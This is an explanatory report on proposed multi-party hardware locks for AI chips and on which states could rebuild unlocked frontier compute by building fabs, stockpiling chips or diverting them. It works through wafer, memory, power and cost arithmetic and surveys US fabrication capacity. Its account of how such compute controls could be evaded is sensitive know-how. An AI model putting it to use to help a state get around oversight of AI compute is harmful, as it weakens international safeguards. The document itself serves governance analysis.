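# Which states could rebuild frontier AI compute

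## What distributed control of AI chips is, and what rebuilding would mean

Distributed compute control is an arrangement in which AI chips run, or run certain work, only while several independent parties consent. These parties, called keyholders, would most plausibly be governments, and none could grant permission alone. The chips are the specialised processors, mostly Nvidia designs, that companies install by the tens of thousands in data centres to train and operate large AI models. At present, anyone who has such a chip and the electricity to power it can use it. A governed chip is one that needs the keyholders' consent, and an unlocked chip is one that its holder can run without anyone else's consent.

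Distributed control of AI chips is so far only a proposal. If it came into force and a state rejected it, the governed chips in that state's data centres would stop working once the other keyholders withheld consent. The state could then try to rebuild, which means replacing the governed chips with enough unlocked ones, housed and powered, to train or run frontier models (the most capable models of their day). A state that already had large data centres would keep the buildings, grid connections and cooling plant, so it would mainly lack chips.

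### Why several governments should hold the keys

The case for shared keys starts from distrust between states. In *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute*, a report for the research funder ARIA, Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2025) describe major powers as reluctant to restrain their own AI industries without credible assurance that rivals will do the same. A treaty alone gives weak assurance, because a strong state can sign it, follow it for some years and drop it when leaving becomes advantageous. If the hardware needs cryptographic signatures from several governments, the strong state cannot leave so quickly, and weaker states have some reason to rely on its promises.

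Another argument concerns the concentration of power. In *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025), Aarne and Petrie observe that if a military consists largely of AI systems, whoever controls those systems in effect controls the country. In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2024), Belfield compares private, national and allied projects for building advanced AI on seven properties. He ranks the national project last on three of them: avoiding an adversarial race, keeping the peace and resisting misuse. The ranking is a judgement not based on measurement, and the joint project he proposes between the United States and its allies would exclude China.

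Aarne and Petrie also outline a mutual veto between rivals, in which each bloc of states could disable much of the others' AI computing power. The veto is meant to give a lagging state something to bargain with when it wants the leader to slow down or share technology. Aarne and Petrie do not expect the blocs to use it regularly.

One objection is that a veto over computing would give governments great power, which they could abuse. Petrie and colleagues concede this and answer that rules should need the approval of several major states, so that no single state could use them for its own political ends. This protects against one hostile keyholder but does less for a state that most keyholders oppose, and such a state would have the strongest motive to rebuild.

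### How a multi-party lock would work

The fullest design is Petrie and colleagues' flexible hardware-enabled guarantee, or flexHEG. It adds a small auxiliary computer and a sealed enclosure to an AI chip. All data and instructions entering or leaving the chip pass through the computer, called the guarantee processor. The enclosure surrounds the chip, its memory and the guarantee processor.

Permission comes as an operating licence, a short digital message that specifies what the chip may do and until when. Keyholders sign the message with secret cryptographic keys. The guarantee processor holds the matching public keys, which can verify signatures but not create them. If the signatures and date are valid, the processor lets the work proceed. If the licence expires before a new one arrives, it blocks the chip. The owner controls which messages reach the hardware and could withhold a "stop"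 command, so the licence expires without one.

The enclosure protects this mechanism from physical interference. If its sensors detect tampering, it erases the secrets inside, including the key with which the device proves its identity. Designers can also make the device respond by blowing many microscopic fuses, which permanently disables the AI chip. According to *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025), an enclosure that reveals tampering is enough for checking what a chip has done in the past, but guaranteeing what it will do in future also requires the disabling response.

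The number of signatures a licence needs is a political choice. If there are *n* keyholders and a licence needs *k* signatures, any *k* governments can run the chips against the wishes of the rest, and any *n* − *k* + 1 can stop them. With five keyholders, a unanimity rule lets any one government stop the chips, while majority rule requires three governments to run them and three to stop them. Petrie and colleagues also mention a rule under which a licence from any one government suffices. That protects owners against a hostile keyholder, but it lets a single government run chips alone, which distributed control is meant to prevent. Majority rule would barely constrain a state with two dependable allies among five keyholders, so that state would have no need to rebuild.

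Keyholders could demand signatures only for very large training runs, or they could require a licence for any use of a chip. Petrie and colleagues suggest softening the wider version with a baseline ruleset, which would guarantee that small clusters and work the keyholders had approved in advance could continue after a licence lapsed. A state cut off from frontier training might therefore keep its hospital software and weather models, so its only reason to rebuild would be to train frontier models.

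Rivals would also have to trust the lock. One solution from Aarne and Petrie is for two blocs to each design and make a guarantee processor to the same specification. All traffic would pass through both processors, and the device would lock if their outputs differed. They suppose this might raise the security hardware's share of the system's cost from 5 percent to 10 percent.

### Which parts exist

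Several of the necessary components are already available. Nvidia's recent processors offer confidential computing, which encrypts data travelling between the AI chip and the server's main processor and lets the chip prove its configuration to an outsider. Engineers could adapt open-source designs for security processors, such as OpenTitan and Caliptra, to serve as guarantee processors. Nvidia's H100 data-centre chip contains counters that record how many operations it performs. AI computing power is usually measured in H100-equivalents, each equal to the power of one H100.

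The lock as a whole is still a design. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) grades 20 proposed mechanisms on a four-step scale from "currently deployable" to "speculative". It rates cloud companies' billing records and coarse monitoring of electricity use as deployable. It rates on-chip metering of computation, the category in which it places flexHEG, as needing research and development, meaning that the idea is technically plausible but lacks a working prototype. The paper counts metering and enforcement built into the hardware among the least mature mechanisms, and they are the ones a treaty would need most. No published work has yet shown how much a guarantee processor would slow a chip by handling all its traffic.

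Silicon area looks like a smaller obstacle. Ansari describes an alternative design by James Petrie that spreads 10,000 small security blocks across the chip, each with fewer than 40,000 transistors and able to switch off essential logic. Together the blocks would use at most 400 million transistors, or half a percent of the H100's 80 billion.

Petrie and Aarne describe several ways to add a lock to chips. Building it into the chip or its circuit board gives the best security but takes the longest. Retrofitted parts, such as a replacement network card, could reach existing machines sooner. Modified firmware, the low-level code that runs a device, could make today's chips require periodic authorisation without new hardware, though it would rely on whatever security those chips already have.

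For the built-in version, they estimate that changing all leading designs would take 1 to 4 years. The previous generation would then remain useful for frontier development for another 2.7 to 3.9 years, based on data from the research group Epoch AI. The total is 3.7 to 7.9 years from the day a manufacturer starts serious work. Ansari estimates 5.5 to 8 years, with 18 months to 4 years for development and 4 more years for the technology to spread. The two estimates are not fully independent, because Ansari's figures come from an earlier study led by Aarne, so their agreement is weaker evidence that they are right.

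### Three ways to hold unlocked chips

A state that wanted to run AI without the keyholders could make unlocked chips, obtain them abroad, or keep old ones that never had a lock.

Making new chips requires a fab, a factory that produces chips on silicon wafers, as well as suppliers of memory and of the later assembly steps. In principle, this is the only route to rebuilding that a lock does not affect. Petrie and colleagues acknowledge that a state capable of chip production could gradually leave any agreement by making chips without the lock again. Aarne and Petrie add that nothing in the hardware scheme would prevent this, so the participating countries would have to keep renegotiating which chips need a lock.

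A state can obtain chips abroad by buying them openly from a country outside the arrangement, or through diversion, which means moving chips to a buyer or country for which they had no licence. Smuggling is the illegal transport that completes a diversion. Diversion works under today's export controls because a smuggled H100 performs as well in one country as in another. A governed chip, however, keeps its guarantee processor and enclosure wherever it goes, and it still needs fresh licences. The new holder can connect it to power and load software, but once the last licence has lapsed, the chip does only what the baseline rules allow, and only the people it was taken from could renew the licence. Belfield makes the more general point that a diverted chip is not useful without multiparty approval.

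The same applies to seizure at home. A government that sent soldiers into its own data centres would hold many governed chips but would still need the other keyholders' signatures to run them. Smuggling therefore helps a rebuild only when the chips are unlocked, either because they are old stock or because they come from a factory outside the arrangement.

No multi-party lock is currently in service, so all existing frontier AI chips count as unlocked. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, cite an Epoch AI count of 20.2 million such chips worldwide. Epoch traced 15.7 million to the companies that own them and identified the buildings that house about 15 percent of the total, though it looked only for large and visible sites. Aarne and Petrie propose that governments take a census of unlocked chips and recall some for retrofitting. Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*,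 warns that states that expect restrictions might stockpile chips beforehand.

Researchers disagree about how much a stockpile is worth. Belfield holds that state-of-the-art chips are hard to stockpile because each generation falls behind within years or even months, and a company that cannot buy the next one can no longer compete. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) respond to a similar argument by saying that the danger lies in the absolute number of chips outside supervision, whatever their share of the world total.

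The two positions concern states with different goals. Matching the best current models takes computing power on the scale of a state's rivals, so old chips lose their value for that purpose as rivals build. If a state instead wants some fixed capability, the amount of computing it needs stays the same, and an old chip remains useful for as long as it works. Running a model also takes far less computing power than training one. By Barnett's figures, a frontier model may need 10,000 or 100,000 processors to train and only a few to run. Old chips are therefore more useful to a state that already has a good model than to one that still has to train it.

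Petrie and Aarne note that if growth in installed computing power slowed, old chips would stay relevant for longer than their 2.7 to 3.9 years. An agreement that held back the construction of new data centres would therefore have the side effect of making chips left over from before the lock more valuable to anyone who had kept them.

### Why treaty drafts restrict factories more tightly than chips

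The draft treaty of Scher and colleagues would ban large training runs outright, so its aim differs from that of distributed control, but it has to solve the same problem of withdrawal. Its trade rules treat chip-making equipment as a greater danger than AI chips. Sales of chips between member states have a presumption of approval, while each sale of equipment needs the consensus of an executive council, initially made up of the United States and China. The council must weigh the risk that the buyer will divert the equipment or leave the treaty.

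The reason is that, according to Scher and colleagues, an AI chip works for a few years, while manufacturing capacity can supply new chips for many. In an invented example where each chip stays useful for four years, a state that imports 400,000 chips and then loses access to the market has no useful chips left after the fourth year. A state with a factory that makes 100,000 a year reaches the same 400,000 in four years and holds that level for as long as the factory runs. The drafters worry most about a country that joins the treaty, builds up a chip industry under its protection and then withdraws. They would also let the council cap yearly chip production, so that no member accumulates the means for a quick exit.

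Existing stocks of chips are still the more immediate danger. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that breakout time, the interval between a state's decision to defy the treaty and its success, is short if existing chips survive. They estimate that if the world decommissioned both the chips and the supply chain, a country might need a decade or more to build the necessary infrastructure. That estimate assumes a start from nothing, so it should not be applied to a state with working fabs, trained engineers and a warehouse of older chips.

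### When the rebuilder does not hide

Much of the treaty literature focuses on the risk of secret cheating. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that covert fabs cannot produce frontier AI chips today, because the plants are too complex and large for a covert project to build, and they expect this to hold for some years. They point to how few suppliers there are. One Dutch company, ASML, makes all the extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines, which print the finest circuit patterns. Three firms make high-bandwidth memory, the stacked memory that an AI chip needs beside its processor. The Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC makes almost all advanced processors and dominates the packaging step that joins them to the memory.

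Only part of this argument applies to a government that does not mind being seen. Size is no longer an obstacle, because the government can clear land in view of satellites, pass subsidies through parliament and advertise for engineers. Complexity and dependence on a handful of suppliers remain obstacles, because an open factory needs the same machines as a hidden one, and a state may be unable to buy or build them.

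Koopmanschap and Barten propose, as a last resort, halting production at any fab that outsiders cannot monitor. This would not stop a state that rebuilds openly in fabs on its own territory, because inspectors cannot close a plant that the host government wants to keep open. Koopmanschap and Barten consider only technical feasibility and set aside questions of sovereignty, so this is a limit of their claim, not an error in it. If they are right about covert fabs, any state that rebuilds by manufacturing chips will have to do so openly.

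Barnett argues that governments should keep the supply chain concentrated because a few factories are easier to track than many. He recommends export controls on manufacturing equipment and, at a minimum, limiting sales to jurisdictions likely to comply with a future verification regime. Tracking adds little against a state that announces what it is doing. Export controls are more useful in that case, since a supplier can more readily refuse a buyer that has declared its intentions than one that hides them. Barnett also notes that new semiconductor processes have historically taken decades to mature, which counts against any plan to do without the existing suppliers.

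Belfield's recommendation has two weak points here. Refusing to sell does not affect machines a state already has, and "likely to comply" is a forecast about future governments, several of which a fab may outlast. It also matters whether the industry is concentrated in a few firms or in one country. Belfield places the critical companies in the United States, Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea. While they remain spread out, even a state that hosts some of them depends on the others. If one state moved most of the supply chain within its borders, the industry would be just as concentrated in a few firms, but that state could leave the arrangement by itself.

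A state that rebuilds openly gives other states early warning. Scher and colleagues rely on export controls, diplomacy and sanctions to deal with overt violations, and on stronger measures to disrupt the work if those fail. Petrie and colleagues report a simple game-theoretic model in which the success of an agreement depends largely on warning time. In the model, an agreement holds if the others detect a defection soon enough to keep the defector's chance of winning the race at 75 percent or less. The participants must also put the risk of catastrophe in an uncoordinated race at 10 percent or more, and must not regard victory as massively better than the existing balance of power. The model does not estimate how the number of years spent rebuilding would affect the defector's chance of winning.

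Petrie and colleagues suggest compulsory firmware updates every three months. If licences last as long, a defector's governed chips stop working within that time, while its rivals' chips can keep running. The defector then has its old unlocked chips, which matter less at the frontier as rivals add new ones, and any other unlocked chips it can buy or smuggle. To expand further, it has to wait for its own factories and for the foreign suppliers still willing to equip them.

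## What a frontier-scale cluster requires, and which countries supply it

A state that wanted to manufacture replacements for its governed chips would need a production chain that no single country now has. The chain runs from design software to a grid connection, and for most of the steps, only a few firms do work good enough for a frontier chip.

### From design to data centre

Production starts with a design. According to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*, Nvidia's chips provide more than 60 percent of the world's AI computing power. Google and Amazon, which are also American, supply much of the rest, and China's Huawei has a small but growing share. Engineers lay out a chip's billions of transistors with specialised software, most of it from Synopsys, Cadence and the German-owned Siemens EDA, all based in the United States. A state can keep a finished design after a break with its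 suppliers, but engineers fit each design to one fab's process, and moving it to another fab means redoing much of the layout with the same software.

The fab's wafers are discs of very pure silicon, 300 millimetres across. Japan's Shin-Etsu and Sumco are the largest wafer makers, and Japanese firms also lead in photoresist, the light-sensitive coating that takes the pattern. According to Oxford Economics' *Asia chip exports*, Asia has 75 percent of the world's chip production capacity and key materials. A fab can stop if it lacks a single chemical, so even a small dependence on a rival matters. Ruberry (2026), in *New report shows US chip industry’s reliance on China*, reports that more than 5 percent of the equipment and materials supplied to American chipmakers come from China, the United States' main rival, which also has about 90 percent of the rare earths that chipmaking requires.

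A wafer then goes through hundreds of rounds of coating, printing, etching and cleaning on different machines. Lithography machines do the printing, either ASML's EUV machines or older ones that use deep ultraviolet (DUV) light. The other tools also come from only a few countries. The market researcher TrendForce lists Tokyo Electron, Screen and Ebara in Japan, and ASM and Besi alongside ASML in the Netherlands. The largest American toolmakers are Applied Materials, Lam Research and KLA.

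Chipmakers call each generation of manufacturing a process node and name it in nanometres, with smaller numbers for newer generations. The leading American AI chips use nodes of 3 to 5 nanometres. Epoch AI assumes that TSMC has 85 to 95 percent of world capacity at these nodes, and Samsung and Intel account for most of the remainder. TSMC does almost all of its advanced production in Taiwan, though Stanford HAI notes that the company's American expansion began operating in 2025.

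High-bandwidth memory (HBM) comes from separate factories, and its three makers are SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea and Micron in the United States. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026) describes all three as effectively sold out and predicts that the shortage will last through 2027. Large customers have reportedly offered to pay for SK Hynix's new production lines, including the EUV machines.

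TSMC uses an advanced packaging method called CoWoS, which places the processor and memory side by side on an interposer, a thin layer of silicon with very dense wiring. Conventional packaging cannot fit enough connections into the space. TSMC does most of its CoWoS packaging in Taiwan.

The finished chips go into servers, along with ordinary processors, storage and network cards, and switches link the servers into a cluster. Two American companies, Nvidia and Broadcom, lead in networking chips. Taiwanese manufacturers such as Foxconn and Quanta do much of the assembly. *Is Taiwan's AI engine on fire?* (Chatterjee, 2026) reports that data-processing machines made up 33.5 percent of Taiwan's $574.3 billion of exports from January to August 2026, or about $190 billion. *US Imports More From Taiwan Than China for First Time in Decades* (Bloomberg Law, 2026) attributes the sharp rise in American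 purchases from Taiwan to chips and servers for AI companies.

The last step, building the data centre and its power supply, is the one most countries could manage. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* reports that the largest sites go from empty land to operation in under two years. Elon Musk's company xAI took 122 days to build its first big cluster, Colossus 1 in Memphis, according to OODA Loop's *xAI's Colossus 2*. Chip production is much slower to expand. The American think tank CNAS (2026) calls it a binding constraint on the growth of AI computing, because new manufacturing capacity takes years to build.

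### The arithmetic of two targets

The size of a rebuild determines how much of this chain it would use. Two useful targets are 100,000 H100-equivalents, which would have matched the world's largest AI data centre in September 2024, and 1 million, which is close to the largest of late 2026. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* calculates H100-equivalents by dividing a chip's peak number of 8-bit operations per second by the H100's, so one Google TPUv7 counts as about 2.3. The unit is imperfect because it relies on paper specifications and ignores memory and networking. The simplest case is a cluster made of actual H100s.

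The H100's die, the piece of silicon that becomes the processor, has an area of 814 square millimetres, according to Nvidia's specifications. A wafer of diameter *d* holds roughly π*d*²/(4*A*) − π*d*/√(2*A*) dies of area *A*. The first term divides the wafer's area by the die's, and the second subtracts the incomplete dies around the rim. For a 300-millimetre wafer, this gives 86.8 − 23.4, or about 63 candidate dies. Leaving a 3-millimetre margin at the edge, as Epoch does, reduces the number to about 60.

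Epoch estimates that 50 to 85 percent of dies work at advanced nodes. This share, called the yield, falls as dies get larger. The H100's die is close to the largest that a lithography machine can print in one exposure, so 60 percent is a reasonable assumption. At that yield, each wafer provides about 38 good dies, and 100,000 chips need about 2,600 wafers. The figure ranges from about 1,900 wafers under Epoch's most favourable assumptions to about 3,500 under its least favourable, which include packaging failures.

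Each H100 carries 80 gigabytes of HBM in five stacks of 16 gigabytes, so 100,000 chips need 500,000 stacks. The packaging interposer has to hold the processor and six memory positions, one of them unused in the H100. If each position measures 11 by 11 millimetres, the figure Epoch uses, the parts cover at least 1,540 square millimetres, and the same formula gives about 29 packages per wafer. At a packaging yield of 97 percent, the middle of Epoch's range for this type of CoWoS, 100,000 chips need about 3,600 packaging wafers.

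An H100 in its standard server form draws up to 700 watts. Epoch estimates that a data centre draws roughly twice as much power as its chips, so 100,000 H100s would need about 140 megawatts. OODA Loop's figures for Colossus 1 support this estimate, at about 300 megawatts for some 230,000 chips, or 1.3 kilowatts per chip.

The best available guide to cost is New Carlisle, an Indiana site that Amazon built for the AI company Anthropic. Tech Jacks Solutions reports Epoch's figures for the site as $35 billion and 1.1 gigawatts, or about $32 billion per gigawatt. At that rate, 100,000 H100s would cost about $4.5 billion, including the building and power equipment. New Carlisle uses chips that Amazon designed, so a customer buying from Nvidia might pay more.

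| | 100,000 H100s | 1 million H100s | The larger target as a share of the world total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Processor wafers | 2,600 | 26,000 | 0.8% of advanced wafers in 2025 |
| HBM stacks | 500,000 | 5 million | about 3% of HBM in 2025, by value |
| Packaging wafers | 3,600 | 36,000 | 6% of CoWoS capacity in 2025 |
| Site power | 140 MW | 1,400 MW | 5% of AI data centre power |
| Cost of a complete site | $4.5 billion | $45 billion | – |

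The wafer and packaging shares are based on Epoch AI's estimates of 3.2 to 3.5 million advanced wafers and 580,000 to 625,000 packaging wafers for 2025 chips. The HBM share is the roughest because it is based on Epoch's estimate of a $35 billion market and a price of $12 to $15 per gigabyte, which Epoch applies to an older type of memory. The power share is based on Stanford HAI's figure of 29.6 gigawatts for all AI data centres.

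Newer chips would save electricity. Epoch AI projected that the Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, would reach 1 million H100-equivalents in November 2026, when its computing hardware could draw 824 megawatts. With cooling and other overhead, the site would need 1,000 to 1,150 megawatts. Weaker chips would use more electricity and require more wafers and memory. If a state could make only a processor with a third of the H100's performance, with the same die size and memory, the larger target would take nearly 80,000 wafers and 15 million HBM stacks.

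### Few wafers, scarce skills

A frontier-scale cluster needs few wafers. According to Epoch, the world's fabs finished about 640,000 wafers of the 5-nanometre family, which includes the H100's process, in the last quarter of 2025. At that pace they could make the processors for 100,000 H100s in about nine hours, and for a million in less than four days. A pilot line finishing only 1,000 such wafers a month could make the processors for 100,000 H100s in under three months, and for a million in a little over two years.

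A state could also tolerate poor yield. If only one die in ten worked, a million H100s would need about 160,000 wafers. At Epoch's median price of $17,500 a wafer, these would cost $2.8 billion, a small part of a $45 billion project. Time would be a bigger constraint than money. A line making 10,000 wafers a month would take 16 months to make them, while the pilot line would take 13 years.

Few states can make such wafers at all. Making them requires engineers who have spent years refining one process, and machines whose makers also service them and supply the spare parts. Epoch estimates that fabs make the processor dies only about 16 weeks before the finished product ships, so nearly all the delay in a rebuild would come before the first good wafer.

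Memory and packaging are harder to obtain than their modest shares in the table suggest, because existing customers take most of the supply. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon used about 90 percent of the world's HBM in 2025 and 87 percent of TSMC's CoWoS capacity, but only about 10 percent of its advanced logic capacity. Most of the other advanced wafers go into phones and computers, so an AI company can get more by outbidding the makers of those devices. In the last quarter of 2025 the four companies took 97 percent of all HBM, which left little for any newcomer. In Epoch's breakdown of AI chip component costs for that quarter, memory accounted for 63 percent of spending, packaging for 15 percent and processor dies for 13 percent.

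These figures describe scarcity for companies that can buy from TSMC, and a rebuilding state may not be able to. If TSMC refuses its orders, advanced wafers become as hard for it to get as memory, no matter how many go into phones. The tightest step in production also changes over time. It was packaging in late 2024 and early 2025, but that shortage eased after TSMC raised its packaging capacity about fivefold in two years. A firm that has mastered packaging can evidently expand it fast, but TSMC's expansion is weak evidence of how long a beginner would need.

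Memory is the easiest component to stockpile. Samsung shipped an estimated 7 million stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) to Chinese customers in December 2024, just before American export controls took effect. A million H100s would need only 5 million stacks, although the ones shipped were probably an older, slower type. A state that expected to be cut off from suppliers could also build up a stock, but it would be enough for only a fixed number of chips.

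Cost depends heavily on whether a state buys its chips or makes them. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026) gives their price as tens of thousands of dollars each. Epoch estimates that the components of an H200, an H100 with more memory, cost about $3,480. The parts for a million H200s would cost about $3.5 billion, while the finished chips would cost perhaps $30 billion, assuming a price of $30,000 each. Most of the difference goes to the designer. A state with its own supply chain would save that margin, but it would first have to pay for the fabs, and its early chips would cost far more than TSMC's.

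### How the targets compare with the largest data centres

New Carlisle was the largest AI data centre by power in November 2026. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) estimates that its computing hardware could draw 1,037 megawatts, compared with 946 at Colossus 2 in Tennessee and 824 at Abilene, the next two largest. The city of San Diego draws about 800 megawatts on average. The ranking by computing power is different because the sites use different chips. Epoch's projections for 2026 put Colossus 2 first with 1.1 million H100-equivalents, and Meta's Prometheus site and Abilene at about 1 million each.

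The larger target would thus match one of today's best sites, and the smaller one would be about a tenth of that. Both would soon fall behind the largest sites, because the record for compute at a single site has doubled every seven months since August 2024. Epoch projects 3.7 million H100-equivalents at Meta's Hyperion site in Louisiana by January 2028. A state that reached a million then would have little more than a quarter of the largest site's compute. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* projected that, if trends held, the largest training run would use around 2.5 million H100-equivalents by about 2027.

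For a state seeking a fixed capability, the smaller target is more valuable than this comparison implies, since companies trained the frontier models of late 2024 on clusters of about that size. More states could also reach it. IFP, a Washington think tank, estimated that a million chips, mostly H200s, would have about four times the computing power of all the chips China could make in a year. At that rate, China would need about five months to make enough chips for the smaller target and four years for the larger one.

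### Where the chips are now

Every state would start with some chips already on its territory, and most of the world's AI chips are in the United States. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates that 72 percent of the AI computing power acquired since 2022 is there and about 10 percent is in China, including the chips China makes itself, which leaves about 18 percent in all other countries.

Epoch's estimates, published in October 2026, rest mainly on customs records. *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距* (何, 2026), a Taiwanese news report, explains that factories in Taiwan package nearly all advanced AI chips, so researchers can follow the chips outwards from there. Epoch adds an estimate of domestic production. The American share is growing and reached 78 percent of new computing power in the first half of 2026. China has about 18 percent of the world's AI chips by number, nearly twice its share of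 computing power, because it depends more on weaker chips. Counting chips would therefore make China look much closer to the United States in computing power than it is.

Customs data have an advantage over surveys of individual data centres, which miss any site the researchers cannot find. Epoch's survey covers about 44 percent of the world's AI computing power, and the Federal Reserve (2026) treats the site-based figures for China as lower bounds because they include only verified systems. But customs data can mislead, because traders may misdeclare goods or send them on to a third country. Juniewicz, in *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia*, found that China recorded $3.8 billion of servers arriving from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion leaving for China. The national shares are accurate enough to rank the countries,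 but a small country's share could be quite inaccurate.

Stanford HAI puts the world total at 17.1 million H100-equivalents. If Epoch's country shares apply to that total, the United States has about 12 million, China 1.7 million and all other countries together 3 million. These figures are rough because the two sources' dates do not match exactly. The chips outside the United States and China would probably be enough for three of the larger clusters, but no single government could gather them all.

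Some AI chips are in a different country from the company that owns them. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) counts chips by owner. Epoch estimates that five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71 percent of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, and some of their data centres are abroad. Ownership is the better measure in normal times, but location matters more in a break, because a government can send police to any data centre on its territory, whoever owns it. Malaysia has no leading chip designer or advanced fab, but Epoch projected that a single site in the south of the country, DayOne Nusajaya, would reach 490,000 H100-equivalents in October 2026, almost five times the smaller target.

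### What a country's firms supply and what happens on its soil

The same difference between owning and hosting exists throughout the supply chain, which Cambridge researchers Liu and Turobov mapped in November 2026. Their *AI supply chain country report* divides the chain into 14 layers and 137 elements, such as helium, chip design and data centre capacity. It records which elements each of 47 countries and territories takes part in, and compares the result with what 117 policy documents mention.

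Liu and Turobov call a country's participation in one element a position. A position is headquarters-linked if a firm based in the country supplies the element, wherever the work takes place. It is territorial if the mining, manufacturing or other activity happens in the country, whoever owns the plant. Switzerland has nine headquarters-linked positions but only one territorial position. Vietnam has one headquarters-linked position and four territorial ones, including the assembly and testing of chips.

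Liu and Turobov stress that a government does not gain control just by hosting a firm's headquarters or its plants. In a rebuild, a government could order a firm based in its country to stop selling abroad or to give priority to the state's orders, but the firm's foreign plants are also subject to their host governments' rules. It could seize a foreign-owned plant on its own soil, but the software, spare parts and process knowledge may stay with the parent company. KrASIA's *China snaps up US chip tools via Southeast Asia* reports that two American toolmakers, Applied Materials and KLA, manufacture in Singapore and that a third, Lam Research, is building up capacity in Malaysia. Neither host country could run an American toolmaker's business without its American engineers, and the United States could not immediately replace the output of those factories.

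The dataset measures the breadth of a country's supply better than its strength. The United States and China have several positions in most or all of the 14 layers. Japan takes part in many layers but supplies fewer elements in each. Most European countries are concentrated in a few layers, and many countries in the Gulf and Eastern Europe have positions in only one or two. Several firms supplying the same element count as one position, and a world monopoly counts the same as a minor share of something replaceable. The Netherlands, which has such a monopoly, therefore matters more than its total suggests.

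About a third of the policy documents' references to specific elements concern just four of the 137, among them public subsidies and data governance, and a third of the elements appear in no document. Governments tend to name finished products and overlook the materials, packaging and networking behind them. A state that planned a rebuild from its own AI strategy could easily miss the lack of a supplier until after the break.

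### Five criteria for judging a state

Whether a state could rebuild frontier AI compute depends on its chip fabrication, capital, talent, energy and access to diverted chips. These determine what it could build alone, what it could build with the suppliers likely to keep cooperating, and how long each would take.

Fabrication matters most, and the best measure of it is the monthly wafer output and yield of a country's most advanced process node, rather than the node's name. The country also needs high-bandwidth memory (HBM) and advanced packaging, because even excellent processors cannot be made into AI chips without memory. Imported tools should count for less than domestic ones, because they lose value once their makers stop servicing them.

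Capital is the easiest requirement to compare across countries. Epoch estimates that the United States was spending 1.4 percent of its GDP on AI data centres, hardware and networking in early 2026. At the same rate, an economy of about $3.2 trillion could pay for the larger target in a year, and one of about $320 billion could pay for the smaller. Fabs would cost extra. Many states have large enough economies, so money will seldom determine which ones can rebuild, except where sanctions prevent a government from spending it.

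The relevant talent falls into two groups that rarely overlap: engineers who run fabs and researchers who train models. Talent statistics usually cover the researchers. Stanford HAI finds that Switzerland and Singapore have the most AI researchers and developers per head, but neither makes frontier AI chips. Experience on a working advanced production line is the better measure of whether a state could rebuild by manufacturing chips. A state can acquire that experience only by hiring people who have it or by running such a line for years.

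A state needs about 140 megawatts of power for the smaller target and 1,000 to 1,400 for the larger, available at one site or a few well-connected ones. Any power that governed chips used to draw counts towards this. A state with spare electricity can make up for inferior chips by running more of them, so the energy criterion matters most where fabrication is weak.

Access to diverted chips covers only unlocked chips: old stock inside the country, chips that foreign companies keep there, and whatever smugglers can bring in. These chips are ready to use, so they are the quickest source for a state without a fab or packaging plant. But their number is limited, and replacements for failed chips must again come from abroad.

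## The United States

The United States would lose more computing power than any other country if its governed chips stopped, but it would also have the most to rebuild with. It has about 12 million H100-equivalents on its territory. American firms design most of the world's AI chips, supply nearly all the design software and build much of the factory equipment. Production is the weak point because, although American plants can print advanced processors, plants in Taiwan join them to memory that comes mostly from South Korea.

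Private companies own most of the country's AI chips. Epoch AI estimates that the five largest owners, all American, raised their share of the world's AI computing power from 63 percent in early 2024 to 71 percent at the end of 2025. Google alone had about 5 million H100-equivalents, five times the larger rebuilding target, and most of them were its own TPU processors. OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all their computing from cloud providers, so a government that wanted to direct the use of the country's chips would deal mainly with cloud companies.

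All of these chips are unlocked today, so a US government could keep running them if distributed control covered only new chips. Rebuilding would be harder if owners had retrofitted or surrendered their old chips before the break. Even then, the smaller target of 100,000 H100-equivalents is only 0.8 percent of the present American stock, and the target of 1 million is about 8 percent. If a census missed 1 percent of the chips, the government would have enough for the smaller target on the first day.

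### Advanced fabs on American soil

TSMC's site in Phoenix, Arizona, would be the most useful at short notice. Its first fab has made chips in volume on N4, a 4-nanometre-class process, since late 2024, according to GeekRadar's *TSMC breaks ground on its fifth Arizona fab* (2026). N4 is in the same family as the H100's process, so the fab could make similar dies with little redesign. Industrial Info's *TSMC's Phoenix Fab 21 Expansion Strengthens US Semiconductor Manufacturing* puts its output at 10,000 to 30,000 wafers a month. Tom's Hardware's *Analyzing TSMC's fab expansion roadmap* (2026) reports that TSMC is raising the fab's capacity 1.8-fold during 2026, so output is more likely to be in the upper half of that range by the end of the year. Even 10,000 wafers a month would supply the processors for 100,000 H100s in about eight days, and for a million in under three months.

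TSMC's second Phoenix fab shows how long it can take to start production after a building is finished. TSMC completed the structure in 2025. *TSMC's Arizona expansion moves past initial hurdles* (Chen, 2026) reported that equipment would start moving in during the last quarter of 2026, and TSMC aims for volume production of 3-nanometre chips in the second half of 2027. Focus Taiwan reports that TSMC brought the production date forward from 2028 because American customers pressed for it. The third fab should receive its tools in September 2027 and make 2-nanometre-class chips by the end of the decade.

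TSMC plans six fabs, two packaging plants and a research centre in Arizona. In July 2026 it said it intended to add several more fabs, for a total investment of $265 billion. The long-term aim is at least 100,000 wafers a month, according to Tom's Hardware's *TSMC to build 30% of its 2nm and more advanced chips*, but TSMC has set no date for this.

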